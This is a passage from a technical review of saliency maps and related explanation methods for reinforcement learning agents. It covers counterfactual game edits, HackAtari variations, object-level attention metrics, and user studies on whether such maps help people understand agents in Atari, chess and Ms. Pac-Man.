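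The visual impression had some basis in the blur maps, but the enemies' distance probably didn't cause their brightness. Enemies close in as a game of Amidar goes on, for instance, so anything else that changes over the game could be what makes them brighter. The case shows that one can't infer from bright enemies that the agent watches out for nearby ones.

The agent may not have needed to watch out for enemies. In *Toybox*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) noticed that Amidar's enemies move in fixed loops, and tested agents against enemies that moved by other rules, such as turning at random or chasing the player on sight. When the enemies started close to the player, one agent did surprisingly well because it used up its jumps, which let a player pass over enemies, at the start of the game. Without jumps, it died quickly under every rule except the one from training. Tosch and colleagues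 suggest that their agents had memorised the enemies' paths rather than learned to avoid enemies. A saliency map that doesn't vary with the enemies' distance from the player could be perfectly faithful to such an agent.

Tosch and colleagues also tested Space Invaders, where the player can hide under three shields. Greydanus and colleagues had suggested that brightness above the player's ship might mean the agent was checking whether the ship was protected. When Tosch and colleagues removed two or all three shields, the agent stayed in the same places as before. This weakens the suggestion only slightly, because they tested a different agent and even random play scores fairly well in their version of the game.

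Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool, not an explanatory one. Their cases justify treating a map as a source of hypotheses. But the cases can't show how often maps mislead, because they come from two games and one learning algorithm, and the researchers picked patterns that were unusual, interesting or already popular. The method also suits only agents without recurrent memory, because that memory would carry the effects of one change into the next test.

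### Making the games easier

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) altered games on a much larger scale. Its software, HackAtari, overwrites values in the console's memory while the original game runs, and offers more than 224 variations across more than 33 games. In one variation of Pong, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is moving toward the agent. HackAtari reads the ball's horizontal speed from memory to detect its direction, then keeps the opponent still by replacing its position with the previous one.

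That variation targets the shortcut Delfosse and colleagues found, in which agents follow the opponent's paddle. Importance maps for these agents highlight the ball and both paddles. Blüml and colleagues argue that only altering the environment can expose such a shortcut explicitly. This claim is slightly too strong, since Danesh and colleagues exposed a different Pong shortcut by editing a machine extracted from the network. The maps also did highlight the opponent's paddle, though a viewer had no reason to find that suspicious.

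Most of the variations make the game easier, or at least no harder for a person. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, one variation stops all the cars. An agent may fail on a harder game because of the added difficulty, but difficulty can't explain a failure when the cars are stopped. Blüml and colleagues tested agents on variations of 17 games, and every type of agent lost a significant part of its score. In a study with 128 people, those who had practised a game for 10 to 15 minutes adapted far better than the agents.

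The agents had trained with a one-in-four chance that the game would repeat their previous action, so they probably didn't fail because they were replaying a fixed sequence of moves. A drop in score shows that the agent's play depended on something the variation changed. When the variation changes only one thing, such as the opponent's movement, we also know what the play depended on. We still don't know how the network used it, as with the score in Amidar.

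### Adding up saliency by object

Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf began to make saliency maps themselves more reliable, which neither of the projects above does. *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (2024) turns the maps into numbers that can be compared across many agents. With two more researchers, they extended the work in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which cites Atrey and colleagues' survey and responds with a procedure. The team add up the saliency of each object, follow the totals through training, compare agents trained under different conditions, test whether the differences show up in behaviour, and repeat the analysis with other saliency methods.

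They call an object's share of the total the agent's "attention" to it, whether or not the network contains an attention layer. To calculate the shares, they:

1. choose a list of objects and label their pixels in 50 frames in which every object is visible and none overlap;
2. use layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network, to find how much each unit in the last hidden layer contributed, and keep the top units that together account for 90% of the total;
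3. pass each of these units back to the screen and add up the relevance that lands on each object;
4. weight each unit's result by that unit's own contribution, add the results together and average over the frames.

For an object o, with N frames x and the selected units k, this gives

h(o) = (1/N) Σ_x Σ_k R_k(x) · R_o^(k)(x)

Suppose one unit contributes 0.7 of the output, with 0.8 of its relevance on the ball and 0.2 on the bricks. Another contributes the remaining 0.3, with 0.1 of its relevance on the ball and 0.9 on the bricks. The ball's total relevance is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59, and the bricks' is 0.41.

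The 2024 version used 150 frames and averaged the relevance over an object's pixels instead of adding it up. Adding it up favours large objects. If a ball of 4 pixels has a relevance of 5 per pixel and a brick wall of 1,000 pixels has 0.03 per pixel, the totals are 20 and 30, so the bricks get 60% of the attention, even though the ball's average is more than 160 times the wall's. With totals, it is therefore safer to compare attention to the bricks between two agents than to compare attention to the bricks and the ball in one agent.

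### Recolouring the bricks

In the first experiment, the team trained ten Breakout agents with each of four algorithms. DQN (from Mnih and colleagues' Atari work) and its variant QR-DQN estimate action values. A2C and PPO learn a policy directly, along with a state value.

Early in training, all four kinds of agent shifted their attention from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle, before their play noticeably improved. By the end of training, DQN and QR-DQN agents had about 60% of their attention on the bricks, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO agents. Final scores did not match this split, since QR-DQN scored about 400, like A2C and PPO, while DQN scored about 200.

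If the profiles are right, changing the bricks should hurt the first two algorithms more. The team recoloured the bricks and measured the relative change in reward:

Δr = (reward with the change − normal reward) / normal reward

A Δr of −1 means that the agent scored nothing. Δr approached −1 for DQN and QR-DQN but stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO. As a control, the researchers recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together covered a similar number of pixels. This had no measurable effect on any agent.

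This is a much better test than looking at a map, since the profiles led to a prediction about behaviour that could have failed. But the algorithms differ in many other ways, so attention to the bricks might only have accompanied the real cause of the fragility. The team therefore varied the size of the replay buffer, a likely cause, which stores past experience that DQN keeps learning from. With large buffers of 100,000 steps or more, DQN's attention to the bricks rose from about 25% to about 60%. Agents with smaller buffers paid less attention to the bricks and coped better when the bricks changed colour, at a similar level of performance. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, so something else must contribute there.

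The gradient, SmoothGrad (an average of gradients over noisy copies of the image) and blur methods also showed that DQN and QR-DQN favoured the bricks. SmoothGrad also gave the bricks more weight than the other methods did in A2C and PPO agents. The team attributes this to noise in the maps, which spreads saliency from the ball and the score onto nearby bricks.

The profile predicts which agents are fragile, but not how fragile they are. A2C and PPO had a fifth of their attention on the bricks, yet recolouring the bricks barely affected their play. The profile also doesn't show how an agent uses the bricks. In Breakout, the bricks determine how many points remain to be won, so a network that estimates action values has a good reason to depend on them. But if the bricks had affected all the action values equally, recolouring them wouldn't have changed the choice of action. The collapse in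 play shows that the new colour disrupted that choice too.

### Two balls in Pong

Atari games have fixed rewards, so the team built three versions of Pong to see how rewards affect attention. The baseline has one ball. The distractor version adds a second ball that carries no reward. In the dual version, the agent gains 1 point each time it returns the second ball and loses 1 point each time it misses.

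Agents in the distractor version paid most attention to the first ball, and agents in the dual version to the second. The team compared 50 agents from each version using a statistic that is 0 when profiles are no more alike within groups than between them, and 1 when the groups separate completely. The result was 0.97, with a p-value of 0.01, the lowest possible with the 99 random reshufflings the test used.

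To link attention to behaviour, the team put 20 trained agents per version through 100 trials in which both balls reached the agent's side at the same moment, farther apart than the length of the paddle, so the agent could return only one. Agents mostly went for the ball that had received more attention. The distractor agents still paid some attention to the worthless ball and, consistent with this, hit it some of the time. To rule out a preference for one colour, they trained 20 new agents per version with the balls' colours swapped, and the attention pattern stayed the same.

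The main agreement between attention and choice is less impressive than it looks, because we could have predicted it from the rules. An agent that earns a point for every return of the second ball has good reason to track that ball and go for it. The distractor agents are better evidence, because the rewards give them no reason to pay attention to the second ball or chase it. The evidence would be stronger still if, among agents trained on the same version, those that paid more attention to the second ball also hit it more often.

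### Buttons that move

The last experiment used a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. A screen showed a colour, and the agent had four seconds to press the button of that colour. The agent received camera images and proprioception, which is information about the position and movement of its joints and muscles.

Agents trained on this task relied more on proprioception than on vision. The team suspected that this was because the buttons never moved. An agent can learn which posture presses which button, much as people type without looking at the keys, so it only needs to see the screen. They therefore trained ten more agents in a version that randomly shifted the buttons by 10 cm. These agents paid significantly more attention to the buttons (p = 0.009), with a large difference of 1.31 standard deviations between the group averages.

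But the two groups also differed in skill. The agents with fixed buttons scored 76.4 on average, and those with moving buttons scored −4.5. The second group had largely failed to learn the task, so their greater attention to the buttons might reflect unfinished training rather than a better strategy. When the team repeated the analysis with gradient maps, the average difference was in the same direction, but the statistical test was inconclusive.

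Moving the buttons for the agents trained with fixed buttons would test the suspicion more directly. If the agents reached for the old positions, that would show that they rely on posture, without the need for a saliency method. The paper instead compares only agents that trained under different conditions.

### What an object profile can miss

Someone has to choose the objects in advance. For Breakout, the list was the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the score. A tunnel is a gap in the bricks and isn't on the list, so the profile cannot be used to test the claim that Atrey and colleagues tested first. The team acknowledge that relations such as distance and speed are also hard to label. The objects' size also affects how much attention they are measured as receiving. In a version of Pong with a ball twice as large, the ball received substantially more attention even before training.

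Each profile averages 50 frames. The team tried between 5 and 200 and found that the overall pattern stayed the same, although the exact values changed. The greater risk is that an average hides rare decisions. A situation that comes up in 1 frame in 100 has a 60% chance of being absent from a random sample of 50. The sample also isn't random, because every object must be visible and no objects may overlap. Each Ms. Pac-Man frame therefore has to include a fruit, which appears only occasionally, and the sample can leave out the moments when a ball touches a paddle or a ghost catches the player.

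Another problem for A2C and PPO is that the team trace relevance from a layer used both to choose the action and to estimate the state's value. A unit in that layer can therefore carry information that matters only for the value estimate. Suppose one unit computes ball + bricks, another computes bricks, and the policy subtracts the second from the first. The bricks cancel out, so the action depends only on the ball. But the version of relevance propagation that the team used for Atari counts only positive contributions, so it passes all the relevance to the first unit. If the ball and bricks contribute equally to that unit, the bricks receive half of the relevance.

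An agent like this would appear to pay attention to the bricks but would play just as well if their colour changed. That could be why the performance of A2C and PPO barely dropped in the Breakout test, although a fifth of their attention was on the bricks.

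## Whether saliency maps help people understand an agent

A saliency map can match the network perfectly and still mislead the person looking at it. To find out whether maps help, researchers have to show them to people and ask questions that have right answers. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents, of which only 16 included a user study.

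### What a user study can measure

Researchers usually test explanations by asking people to predict the agent's next action, describe its strategy, choose the better of two agents, or rate their satisfaction with the explanation and their trust in the agent. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) points out that each kind of test assumes a definition of understanding. Using ratings assumes that people who feel they understand an agent do understand it.

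That assumption fails when someone is satisfied by a heatmap that highlights the key, even though the step-counting agent is only counting steps. Trust ratings are also a problem because more trust is an improvement only if the agent deserves it, and a good explanation of a bad agent should lower trust. Asking people to choose between two agents avoids this problem because one choice is correct.

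Predictions can also be right or wrong, but people can get them right for the wrong reason. Someone who thinks the step-counting agent looks for the key will correctly predict "take" in every ordinary game, so the mistake shows up only if the key moves.

### Spotting a planted cue

Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one that had learned to read its moves from hint pixels and a control agent that had not. The students said which agent had the more robust strategy after watching the videos without saliency maps, and again after watching the same videos with maps. The share who chose the control agent rose from 35.5% to 58.1%, the share who chose the hint-reading agent fell from 48.4% to 25.8%, and the rest couldn't tell.

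The group was small, and the rise was from 11 students to 18. How strong this evidence is depends on how many students changed their minds in each direction, which the paper doesn't report. If seven switched to the control agent and nobody switched away, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in 64. If ten switched to it and three switched away, it would occur about one time in 11.

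Everyone saw the plain videos first, and no group watched them a second time without the maps. Some of the change could come from seeing the videos again or from guessing what the researchers hoped to find. But the students' comments suggest that the maps mattered. The students generally said they had switched after seeing that one agent attended mainly to "the green dots". With the maps, 67.7% named the hint pixels as that agent's main source of information, the same share that had named the ball before.

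But this cue was easy to spot, and because it had nothing to do with Breakout, viewers could see that something was wrong without knowing how the agent played. Even so, 13 of the 31 students did not choose the control agent.

### Choosing which moments to show

A short video shows only a few of an agent's decisions. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested whether the choice of which moments to show matters more than the saliency maps. They recruited 133 people online and used three Ms. Pac-Man agents. One had trained on the ordinary score, one received rewards only for eating power pills, and one lost extra points when a ghost caught it.

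Each participant saw a summary of each agent, a video built around five moments of play. For some participants, the researchers picked the moments at random. For the others, they used an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which ranks states by

I(s) = (the highest Q(s,a)) − (the second-highest Q(s,a))

and skips states that closely resemble ones it has already chosen. About half of each group also saw saliency maps, drawn in green over the video using a form of layer-wise relevance propagation.

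If the agent's estimates are accurate, the gap in the key-and-door game is 8 at the step where the agent can take the key and 0 everywhere else. The summary would therefore include that step even for an agent that always takes the key, although RUDDER would give the step no reward. But the formula can miss a critical moment when two actions do the same thing. In Ms. Pac-Man, "left" and "up-left" are often interchangeable. If the agent has to go left to survive and has learned the value of both actions, the gap is close to zero.

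Participants first described each agent's strategy and selected up to three objects that mattered most to it, losing points for wrong choices. They then compared the agents in pairs and chose which one they would want to play on their behalf, earning a small bonus if they picked the better player.

| Moments shown | Saliency maps | Average object score | Correct comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% |
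| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

Showing important moments significantly improved the object scores, both with and without maps. It also improved performance on the comparisons when there were no maps, from barely better than guessing to 70%. The maps had no significant effect on either measure.

With random moments, the maps may have made the object scores worse. Huber and colleagues tested only for an improvement and got a p-value of 0.965. A test for a difference in either direction would give about 0.07.

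The maps looked more useful for the written descriptions. Among people who saw important moments, the average score was 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without (p = 0.088), mainly because more people with maps wrote that the agent attended to the area around Pac-Man. The scoring key counted this as correct for all three agents, but the maps were bright there, so people could earn the point by describing the map. Such an answer shows that they had read the map, but it is weak evidence that they knew what the agent was trying to achieve.

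Many people seem to have ignored the maps. Fewer than a third of the reasons participants gave for choosing objects mentioned the green highlighting, and even fewer of their reasons for choosing an agent did. In pilot tests, some agents had maps that were bright in many places because they had not yet learned what was important, but some people thought these agents were good because they seemed to be considering more information. Participants with training in AI seemed to choose between agents better with maps than without, but each condition had only four or five of them.

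### Splitting a value by type of reward

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, compared saliency maps with reward decomposition, which splits an action value by type of reward:

Q(s,a) = Σ_c Q_c(s,a)

Here Q_c is the return the agent expects from rewards of type c. Suppose attacking one fort is worth +90 for damage to enemies and −60 for damage to friends, while attacking another is worth +40 and −5. The totals are 30 and 35, so the agent attacks the second fort. A chart with one bar for each type of reward shows that the agent gives up some damage to enemies to protect its friends. Towers's method, described in the section on gradients, splits the expected return by when the reward is expected to arrive. Both methods need an agent that outputs the separate estimates, and any errors in those estimates also appear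 in the explanations.

In the study, 124 students with no training in AI watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which its tank had to attack an object in one of four quadrants. One group saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both and one saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, the students predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation for it. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions.

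Students who saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). When Anderson and colleagues compared everyone who saw reward bars with everyone who didn't, the bars had a significant effect (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was inconclusive (p = 0.086).

Students also seemed to learn different things from the two explanations. Eight students noticed that the agent expected large penalties for harming friends even when it was attacking enemies, and all eight had seen the reward bars. The agent had learned to expect these penalties during training, when it sometimes attacked friends at random to explore. The trained agent attacked friends only when it had no alternative, so students would not have seen this flaw in its estimates just by watching it play. Fifteen students noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was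 close to death, and ten of them had seen saliency maps. About half of all the students saw each kind of explanation, so by chance alone, all eight students in the first group would have seen reward bars about one time in 256, and at least ten of the 15 in the second would have seen saliency maps about one time in seven.

Neither explanation reliably helped students predict the next action, and no group improved over the 14 decisions. In the three situations with an enemy tank, the two groups with reward bars did best. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy, but many students expected it to protect its friends from them. At three other decisions, students with both explanations did worst and students with none did best.

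Too much information probably contributed. Students with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. At one of the three decisions where they did worst, some of them tried to weigh everything they had seen, while a student with no explanation correctly guessed that the agent would attack the weakest enemy.

### Maps as hints in chess

Puri and colleagues asked 40 chess players to solve 15 puzzles, either without help or with a saliency map for the move that the chess engine Stockfish would play. The players were rated 1600 to 2000, and the puzzles' difficulty averaged 1800.

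| Help | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 56.7% | 78 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67 seconds |
| Blur method | 40.8% | 71 seconds |
| Object removal | 24.6% | 102 seconds |

According to the paper's figures, players with the object-removal maps solved fewer than half as many puzzles as players with no map and took longer, although the text describes these maps as marginally better than no map.

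The study measures whether a map is a good hint. A map that highlights the pieces involved in the correct move gives away part of the answer, so players can do better without learning anything about how Stockfish chose the move. A useful comparison would be a map with the important pieces marked by a strong player. If that map helped as much as SARFA's, the benefit would not depend on explaining an engine.

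The poor results for the other maps still show that a map can be worse than no map. Those maps may be faithful, but highlighting a piece that affects only the engine's estimate of the position will distract someone looking for the best move.

### Guessing an agent's goal

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* lists 32 works on saliency maps, but few user studies from 2025 or 2026 have tested them for game agents. The clearest example is by Towers and colleagues, who trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One learned to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive and one to lose lives quickly. Each of 100 participants saw single game screens with an explanation of the agent's decision and guessed which of the four goals the agent had.

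The table compares four kinds of explanation, each with 400 answers. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants also rated how well they understood each kind from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Correct goals | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards for the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
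| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People's accuracy with saliency maps was indistinguishable from guessing, but their wrong answers had a pattern. For every goal, the most popular answer was wrong. For example, people most often thought that the agent trained to lose lives was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people consider important for a given goal may differ from those the network relies on.

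The ratings are direct evidence against using satisfaction to measure understanding. People rated the description of the next action almost as highly as the video, although they gave about half as many correct answers with it. The expected rewards had the lowest rating but the second-highest accuracy. Participants were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers about saliency maps, and only 24% of those answers were right.

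The comparison is somewhat unfair to SARFA, which explains a single action, while a video of the agent playing comes close to showing its goal. Towers had also helped to develop the two most successful explanation methods, and some participants said the survey confused them.

Other recent studies test different kinds of explanation. *ReShap* (2026) asks people to predict an Atari agent's actions from a simplified version of its policy, and *CausalXRL* (2026) uses causal graphs in a strategy game. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), people who played alongside an agent scored 114 on average with text or audio explanations and 125 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Rachum and colleagues propose to measure whether explanations help repair broken agents, but they have not yet run the test, and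 a language model would make the repairs.

### Why the results differ

Greydanus and colleagues compared two agents that used different parts of the screen, and a saliency map is meant to show which parts an agent uses. The Ms. Pac-Man agents in the other two studies differed in their rewards. Agents with different goals can depend on the same parts of the screen, and all three of Huber and colleagues' agents attended mostly to the area around Pac-Man. People might not have been able to tell those agents apart even with a perfectly faithful map.

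How much a saliency map helps also depends on whether people have to understand one decision or a strategy. In a chess puzzle, they have to find one move, and SARFA's map was made for that move. The participants in Towers and colleagues' study had to work out a long-term goal from one decision. Anderson and colleagues' students had more information when they described the agent's strategy, since they had seen 14 decisions and had up to eight minutes for most of them. Huber and colleagues' participants had to follow a changing map in a video, although they could pause it.

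Earlier studies of image classifiers found that saliency maps helped people slightly. Huber and colleagues think that agents are harder to understand because a viewer must work out both what the highlighted area contains and how it affects later actions.

One experiment could test several of these explanations together. Researchers would show people two agents that always take the key, one that responds to the key's picture and one that counts steps, and give only some of the viewers saliency maps. They would then ask what reward each agent is pursuing and what it would do if the key appeared one step later. Both agents pursue the same reward, so the maps should not help with the first question. Faithful maps should help with the second, because the key would be bright for one agent and dark for the other. Viewers given a false map with a bright key for the step-counting agent would probably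 predict its behaviour worse, but might still report that they understood it better.
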